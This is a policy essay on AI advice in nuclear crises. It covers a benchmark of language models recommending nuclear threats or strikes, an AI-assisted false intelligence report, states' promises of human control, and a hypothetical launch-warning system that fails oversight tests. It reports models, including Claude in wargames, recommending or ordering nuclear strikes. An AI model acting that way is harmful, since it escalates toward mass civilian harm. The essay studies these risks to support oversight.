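*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models as advisers, which recommend actions but leave the decision to someone else, unlike models playing a president. It used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, 76 of them about escalation. Changing which country sought advice and adding sentences about how serious the threat was produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving 380,560 responses.

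In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended threatening nuclear force rather than using it. Every model recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

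These figures look very different from Payne's, partly because they measure different things. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a single nuclear choice was enough for a game to count as one with nuclear use. A model that chose nuclear use on 2 per cent of turns, independently each time, would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of such games. Repetition therefore explains some of the gap, and Payne's scoring, storylines and wider definition of nuclear use may explain much of the rest.

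Jensen and colleagues do not report first use or preemption separately either, but fewer than 2 per cent of answers recommended any nuclear use, so the rate for preemptive nuclear strikes must also be below 2 per cent. In one scenario close to the problem of exposed forces, China had destroyed half of America's nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons, and one option was a nuclear first strike "over fears" that China would destroy the rest. In the published example, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear threat instead.

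The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. The table shows how often all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed, and how often they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations.

| Model | All five answers agreed | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
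| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

This matters when officials want a particular answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The official could then show the president only that answer.

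The models also recommended a nuclear option more often to some countries than to others, on average about 10 per cent of the time for the United States, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 31 per cent for North Korea. Some of the difference may reflect real doctrines, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. The benchmark did not test whether the models also expect more nuclear aggression from North Korea when forecasting its behaviour. If they do, they could make North Korea's enemies quicker to preempt.

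Adding sentences that described an existential threat and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the nuclear share for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

Jensen and colleagues did not test human experts on the scenarios, so their results cannot show whether a model would give a president more aggressive advice than generals would. The Claude and Gemini models in their benchmark are newer than the ones Payne tested, and both studies include GPT-5.2. Neither study covers the models that have since replaced these.

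### When people act on AI advice

The best test would present leaders with the same crisis with AI advice, human advice or no advice, then compare how likely they thought an attack was and what they decided to do. None of the experiments above did this. The European Leadership Network (2026) came somewhat closer with a workshop in which military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with AI-assisted information and reflected on how ambiguity, group dynamics and the AI's output shaped their judgment. Their reflections can reveal problems worth testing, but they cannot show how much the advice changed anyone's readiness to strike.

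An AI-assisted intelligence error can set a military operation in motion. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a report, circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, an analyst using AI had misidentified the cargo, and American forces were preparing to board the ship. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the error. One source thought it had "almost started a war".

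The public accounts do not explain how the analyst used AI or who caught the mistake, so outsiders cannot tell whether a careful analyst without AI would have avoided it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the information came from. The false report concerned a boarding operation, but a false report that Tarsia was fuelling its missiles could spread the same way.

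Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that even accurate advice might make a nuclear strike more likely. Paul Slovic, a psychologist, has long studied "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings fail to keep pace with the number of victims. Leaders also focus too much on a vivid immediate goal, such as stopping an attack, and too little on remote consequences, such as famine. Slovic and Lin fear that AI will worsen both weaknesses by delivering warnings, images and reports faster than anyone can digest them. In their example, AI correctly detects that mobile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets this, perhaps wrongly, as possible preparation for an attack.

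*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) draws its main evidence from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike that would end it sooner without further American deaths. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, 31.6 per cent supported it. In a separate group told it would kill 2 million, 20 times as many, 27.6 per cent still did.

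Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for the larger one fell to 5.1 per cent, but the share who supported *some* nuclear strike rose to 40 per cent, because the larger strike made the smaller one look moderate. This is a serious problem for efforts to improve decisions by having AI generate more options, since adding worse nuclear strikes to the list can make nuclear use more attractive.

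The experiment supports Slovic and Lin's account of how people choose, but it did not test AI. The participants were members of the public with no responsibility for the result, and the strike they considered was meant to shorten a war, not to forestall an attack. It is still a prediction that AI would strengthen these effects, or strengthen them enough to cause preemption.

### How AI could help leaders wait

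AI advice could also make preemption less likely by questioning the evidence for an attack or suggesting alternatives to striking. For example, in the storyline of Payne's games that urged preemption, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It noted that the intelligence had "significant gaps" and that acting on it could cause the war it was trying to prevent. Three turns later, it suggested that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike, which is Schelling's burglar problem. A president who had not considered that possibility would benefit from hearing it.

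Claude later escalated and won that game. In another, it warned of an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then ordered several nuclear strikes. This behavior is alarming in a head of state but less so in an adviser, because a president can accept the warning and reject the recommendation. An office could therefore ask a model only to point out errors and suggest alternatives, without recommending what to do.

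Some evidence suggests that models can add options. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as a choice, the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of their alternatives combined or qualified the listed options, for example diplomacy backed by pressure. Only one of the 40 alternatives across all subjects included a nuclear element. Even modest additions like these can matter. In October 1962 many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they settled on a naval blockade only after days of argument.

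Software can also check for stale information. Keating reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, which outdated data had probably caused, Palantir changed its Maven targeting system to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. A president could learn from a similar check that a report of launchers leaving their garrison was two days old, or that the launchers had left during every exercise for ten years. Whether this would slow a real decision depends on the president's willingness to listen and on whether anyone has set up the software to look for evidence against an attack.

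### Signs that advice is distorting a decision

Several reports may agree because they all rest on one source. Suppose Norland's president puts the chance of an attack by Tarsia at 5 per cent and would strike first if it reached 60 per cent. She then receives a report that is five times as likely to appear if Tarsia is preparing to attack as if it is not. Her estimate should rise to about 21 per cent. Three independent reports of that quality would raise it to about 87 per cent, enough for her to strike. But if AI systems in three agencies have summarised the same intercepted message, she has only one report, and her estimate should still be about 21 per cent. Her staff should be able to trace each claim to the original photograph, intercept or witness.

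A probability that nobody can explain is another bad sign. If a program puts the chance of attack at 70 per cent, the president's staff should be able to say what the estimate was last week, what changed it and what would lower it. This is easier with some software than others. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) explains that systems built on fixed rules give consistent, reproducible answers, whereas neural networks find patterns in ways that are hard to understand. Officials can at least test a neural network by repeating and rewording the question. If the answer swings between 30 and 80 per cent, the president should not rely on the 70 per cent estimate in her briefing.

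One lesson from RYAN is to look for indicators that can only raise the alarm. An analyst may call it preparation for an attack if Tarsia's launchers leave their garrisons, and deception if they stay put. An estimate that rises in both cases contains very little information about Tarsia.

Missing options are often easy to spot. A president who receives three nuclear plans and no diplomatic or defensive alternative has a narrow choice, even if each plan is carefully prepared. She should also ask why the list includes a plan that nobody would choose, because it may make another plan look restrained.

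A lack of dissent is harder to interpret, since advisers sometimes agree because the evidence is good. The KGB officers in London had doubts but left them out of their reports. Adam Stein, who writes about AI in the regulation of civil nuclear power, recommends that reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's, and that organisations periodically do the work without the AI. Norland's analysts could write down their own estimates before they see the program's. If their estimates used to vary widely and now all fall within a few points of the program's, the analysts may have started guessing its answer.

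## Judge whether promised human control is real

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control over nuclear weapons or endorsed the principle. Their promises cover different steps in the launch chain, and none includes a way to tell whether that control would work in a crisis.

### What each state has promised

Several of the texts come from conferences on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France as nuclear-weapon states. The table uses wording that the Arms Control Association collected in July 2026. "Informing" a decision includes detecting an attack, assessing it and preparing options, while "executing" it includes transmitting the order and launching the weapons.

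| Text | Key wording | Informing | Decision | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
| US defense act for 2025, section 1638 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No | Implied | Yes |
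| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Indian statement, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | a human in the loop for "informing and executing" decisions | Yes | Implied | Yes |
| Russian report to the same conference | human judgment has "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
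| Pakistani comment on a UN resolution | supports human control over "employment decisions" | No | Yes | No |

Suppose software alone classifies the radar tracks, reports 200 incoming missiles to Norland's president and recommends a response, and she orders the launch herself. Norland would have kept the promise Biden and Xi made. It would probably have broken the 2022 promise, because no human controlled the steps that informed her decision. But the 2022 text covers only "critical" actions, and each government decides which those are. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) adds that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or recommending targets.

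In October 2022, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The May 2026 version requires a human in the loop for "informing and executing" them. The change may only shorten the sentence, but a government could meet the new wording with a single officer somewhere in the warning process.

Section 1638 covers the other end of the chain, where the president's order is carried out. As long as people did that, software could write the whole assessment and choose the recommended strike. The section is also only a statement of policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of human action, so it does not forbid any particular system.

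China's official account of the Biden–Xi meeting was slightly more explicit than the American one. It described human control over the decision "instead of AI", as Lin notes. China's 2025 white paper instead justifies human control as a way to prevent "unauthorized actions". That concern is about who may give orders, so it does not cover software that misleads an authorised leader.

Pakistan has gone further than the table shows. It endorsed the final document of a 2024 summit in South Korea on military AI, which repeats the broad wording about informing and executing. But endorsing a principle for all nuclear-armed states is a weaker commitment than describing its own procedures would be.

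The Arms Control Association lists no promise of human control from North Korea or Israel. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to control them, and North Korea's law calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command. The closest either state has come to stating a position is its 2025 vote against the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems.

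That vote is weak evidence of what they would automate, since the United Nations also recorded the United States, Britain, France and Russia among the nine states against. The resolution, which cited the British and French promise approvingly, passed with 118 votes in favour and 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes an American objection to "a global governance regime", but the United States was explaining its vote on a broader resolution about military AI.

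### Russia's objection to undefined terms

In its 2026 report to the NPT conference, Russia called decisive human involvement "an absolute constant", according to a translation in the newsletter *Messages from Moscow*. The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind. At the same conference, Russia opposed including human control in the final document. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that Mexico, Indonesia, Switzerland, South Korea and the large Non-Aligned Movement supported the wording. Russia called it unnecessary, and it disappeared from the draft. The conference ended without an agreed document.

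Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. That conclusion seems too broad if, as InDepthNews (2026) reports, only Russia had opposed the wording in earlier drafts.

Russia's wider objection is about definitions. In a December 2024 comment to the UN, it opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. In a June 2026 position paper, it argued that even "AI" lacks an agreed definition, and that discussing restrictions before states share a basic vocabulary would be premature (Russian Federation, 2026).

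The objection has some merit. Two governments could both sign a promise of "meaningful" control while one meant ten minutes of deliberation and the other meant only that a person presses a button. Lin replies that such words are useful even without firm definitions, because they direct attention to what the human is supposed to do. Russia's phrase, "a decisive role", is no better defined. Russia also considers it inappropriate to discuss reliability, explainability and traceability, although discussing them would be a sensible first step toward clearer terms.

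The June paper also shows how broadly a government can interpret human control. Russia says control need not be direct and can include limits on a system's targets or area of operation, the ability to switch the system off in time, trained operators and even supervision of how factories make the parts. A veto would qualify. The paper covers military AI in general, so it does not show that Russia applies this loose standard to nuclear weapons, but nothing in Russia's nuclear promise rules that out.

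### Which promises bear on preemption

A promise that a human will make the decision to use nuclear weapons rules out a machine that launches them based on its own forecast of an attack. A president could still strike first because she trusts a software forecast that an attack is coming. The broader promises, which also cover how decisions are informed, could help in that case if they require people to check the forecast. Section 1638 would not help, because it concerns how people carry out a decision, whatever the reason for it.

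None of the texts in the table commits a state not to strike first. China and India have made that commitment in separate pledges unrelated to AI.

None of them limits the use of AI to track another state's nuclear forces, either. This is still true of the American, Russian and Indian statements of 2026 and the UN resolution, which all concern a state's control over its own weapons. Norland could keep every promise in the table and still build the system Tarsia fears most.

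### What working control requires

A government that wants to know whether its human control is real can test six things.

The person needs enough time to deliberate between the end of the briefing and the last moment at which an order would be useful. Time spent in the briefing doesn't count, because a president who is still listening to a general isn't yet deliberating. Human control would fail this test if leaders in drills regularly chose a response before the second set of sensors could report.

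The person also needs evidence that has not passed through the AI. Lin thinks an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack. Somebody had to look outside those data to recognize the error. A simple test is to switch the AI off during an exercise and ask the officers what the satellites and radars are detecting. If they can't answer, they have no independent evidence.

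It is easy to write a procedure that lets an officer hold back a warning, but harder to establish that the officer would be willing to do it. Inspectors could ask when an officer last held back a warning in an exercise and what happened to that officer's career. A long record without a refusal is a bad sign if some of the alarms were false. The president also needs to be free to refuse, and she may not be if her advisers treat the machine's recommendation as the default and expect her to justify anything else.

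Nothing should launch by default. To check this, a team can run an exercise that cuts off the president, her successors and anyone else with authority, then see whether the system would still send an order. The team should repeat the test at the warning centre, where an unanswered alert may become an official warning.

Operators need training on how the AI fails. This training would include cases in which it gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and what caused the error, such as a type of decoy missing from its training data. The training has failed if operators cannot name a situation in which they should distrust the output, even if they can work every control.

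The last requirement is to run drills that include both false alarms and simulated real attacks, without telling participants which are which. If every alarm were false, officers could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The drills also have to stay off the live warning network, since exercise data caused the 1979 alarm.

Good results in drills are limited evidence that officers would reject real false alarms. If officers correctly reject all of 20 false alarms in drills, their true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, with one serious false alarm every ten years on average, the chance of a mistaken launch in 30 years would be about 34 per cent. Showing that the error rate is below 1 per cent would take about 300 drills without a mistake, and the result would apply only to alarms that resembled the drills. Shanahan,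 writing for the Arms Control Association, calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the complexity of the whole command system in a real crisis.

### A system that keeps the promise and fails the test

Suppose Norland installs a system called Lantern, which merges satellite and radar data, assesses whether an attack is under way and recommends a response. An officer must confirm each warning, the president must approve each launch, and missile crews must turn their keys. Norland can truthfully say it has a human in the loop for informing, making and executing the decision, which satisfies even the broadest wording in the table of promises.

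An inspection finds the following.

| Requirement | What Lantern provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | The recommendation arrives in minute 4, and the president must answer by minute 8, before radar could detect the missiles | Fails |
| Independent evidence | All satellite and radar data reach the officers and the president through Lantern | Fails |
| Freedom to refuse | The rules allow refusal, but the last officer who held back a warning lost the post | Fails |
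| No launch by default | No missile can launch without the president's order | Passes |
| Training on failures | Operators learn the controls but study no errors | Fails |
| Drills with false alarms | All 40 drills last year simulated a real attack, and officers confirmed all 40 | Fails |

Lin describes much the same arrangement, in which an automated chain runs from the sensors to a confident recommendation and a human is involved only at the end. Lantern also has an officer in the middle, but the officer sees only what Lantern displays and has learned that the right answer is always yes.

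The one test Lantern passes is still valuable, because nothing happens if a false alarm sounds while the president is out of contact. But when she is in contact, her approval offers little protection, since nobody around her can discover the error.

Norland could fix most of this without removing the AI. It could send the radar data to a separate screen, move the deadline to minute 17 and include false alarms in the drills. Restoring officers' willingness to refuse would probably take longer, because they would have to see a colleague refuse and keep the job.

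### Why outsiders cannot check

Tarsia would struggle to learn any of this, since satellites cannot photograph software. On-site inspections would help little, according to Lin, because inspectors would have to see the code that is actually running, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that states may have no way to verify each other's human control.

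Even complete access to Lantern's code would not reveal that officers are afraid to refuse. Norland's own government may not know that.

Some physical arrangements are easier to verify. Inspectors could check that Norland stored its warheads away from its missiles, which would prevent an automatic launch whatever the software did. But a state that expects to launch within minutes of a warning cannot accept this arrangement, and it would not work for missile submarines, which carry their warheads on patrol.

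Doubt can cancel much of the benefit of an honest promise. Suppose Norland really does require human approval, and that this keeps its risk of launching by mistake to 0.1 per cent a year. A fully autonomous system would launch at every serious false alarm, or 10 per cent a year. If Tarsia thinks there is one chance in five that Norland has secretly automated its launch, it will estimate the risk at about 2 per cent:

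0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%.

That is about the same risk Tarsia would see in a veto system it knew about, and it would make Tarsia just as quick to launch on warning.

The risk by itself is too low to justify striking first. But in a severe crisis, Tarsia might try to disable the computer it believes controls Norland's missiles, and Norland could interpret that as the start of a disarming attack.

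Some governments may prefer to leave rivals unsure whether nuclear launch is automated, because suspected automation could deter an attack on the leader. Experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggest it could also make nuclear threats modestly more effective.

### The proposed remedies

Governments can start by sorting their own uses of AI. Lin proposes six conditions that make a use less risky:

- mistakes have minor consequences;
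- companies are developing something similar, so there is experience to draw on;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against a clear right answer;
- the rest of the system works without it;
- safeguards can limit the damage if it fails.

The case for using AI is stronger when more of these conditions apply. Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out meets most of them. A program that forecasts an enemy's attack meets few, because forecasting an attack requires judging intentions and nobody can check the answer in time.

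A sceptic would object that counting conditions can hide the one that matters, and Lin accepts that the conditions have no common scale. The list also measures risk mainly from the owner's point of view. Image-recognition software that searches for Tarsia's launchers in peacetime looks fairly safe by this list, because companies make similar products, analysts have time to review the pictures, and the rest of Norland's forces work without it. Yet it may encourage preemption more than a tool inside Norland's command system that looks riskier. Lin treats threats from an enemy's AI separately and doubts that any agreement will reduce them.

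Saltini and Pan argue in War on the Rocks that ruling out a "Skynet", an AI that takes control of the weapons, does little about the real risks of unintended launches. They favour performance standards, which would limit how often the command system may fail and let its designers decide how to meet the limit. Such a standard is better than counting the humans in the chain, because Lantern has plenty and would still fail.

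It is hard to prove that a system meets the standard. Showing by drills alone that fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 leads to a launch would take about 30,000 drills without a mistake, or 82 years at one a day. Engineers can estimate the failure rate of each part and combine the results, but they may miss a fault that affects several parts at once. A software update could also make the earlier tests irrelevant. Performance standards are therefore more useful for identifying bad systems than for certifying that a system is good.

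Fail-safe reviews require less precision. These are independent, periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons might be used accidentally, inadvertently or without authorisation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for a new generation of them in every nuclear-armed state. Isabelle Williams, its author, wants reviewers to stop assuming that systems behave largely as designed and that testing can adequately validate them, and to look beyond nuclear command to intelligence, targeting and cyber operations. She observes that the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

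A review of this kind is the most practical of the proposals because it could have found every fault in Lantern, and Norland could order one tomorrow without Tarsia's consent. But reviewers need security clearances from the government whose work they are judging, and the results will be mostly secret, so a good review may do little to reassure a rival. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association would add independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations, but the Russian Federation insists that any exchange of information about military AI be voluntary. Reviews also look for the risk of unintended launches, so a system that helped a president carry out a deliberate first strike could pass easily.

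States can also agree to tell each other about events that might cause a false alarm. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or interference that could lead to nuclear war. A modern version might cover AI errors, so Norland would warn Tarsia if Lantern mistook a satellite launch for an attack. Advance notice of missile tests also helps, whatever software the other side uses. China notified some countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024.

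Such agreements avoid the problem of inspecting code, but they require states to trust each other when trust is hardest. Tarsia might suspect that a message about a software error was a trick to delay its response. Norland might hesitate to admit the error because doing so would reveal a weakness. China also argues, in a statement reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), that states' nuclear forces and policies differ too much for any risk-reduction measure to apply to all of them. An agreement between two states may therefore be more realistic than one among all nine nuclear-armed states.

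The most ambitious proposal is a treaty against automated launch. Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association in September 2026, calls for a formal, ideally binding commitment to effective human control, and for talks on technical "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. States without nuclear weapons have pressed hardest for human control. At a December 2026 meeting, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to maintain it, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026), but the nuclear powers did not attend.

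Critics doubt that states need a treaty or that one would work. If AI Frontiers is right that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine, a ban would use up diplomatic effort on something nobody plans to do. A government that did want to do it could probably cheat, because of Lin's verification problem. Rivals could not easily check firebreaks either, since they are also software.

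The first criticism is weaker than it looks, because an option that few states want is easy to give up. A treaty could also make a later government explain itself before it automated a launch, and give officers a legal reason to object. But it would not affect Lantern, the tracking of launchers, or the advice a president receives before she decides.

A treaty on alert levels would give inspectors more to look at. Kimball also wants states to move away from postures that call for prompt nuclear retaliation. Slower postures would give leaders time to check whether the machine was wrong. The obstacle is the belief, which Chambers and colleagues share, that readiness to fire quickly deters an attack. A state that believes its missiles are becoming easier to find will be even less willing to slow down.
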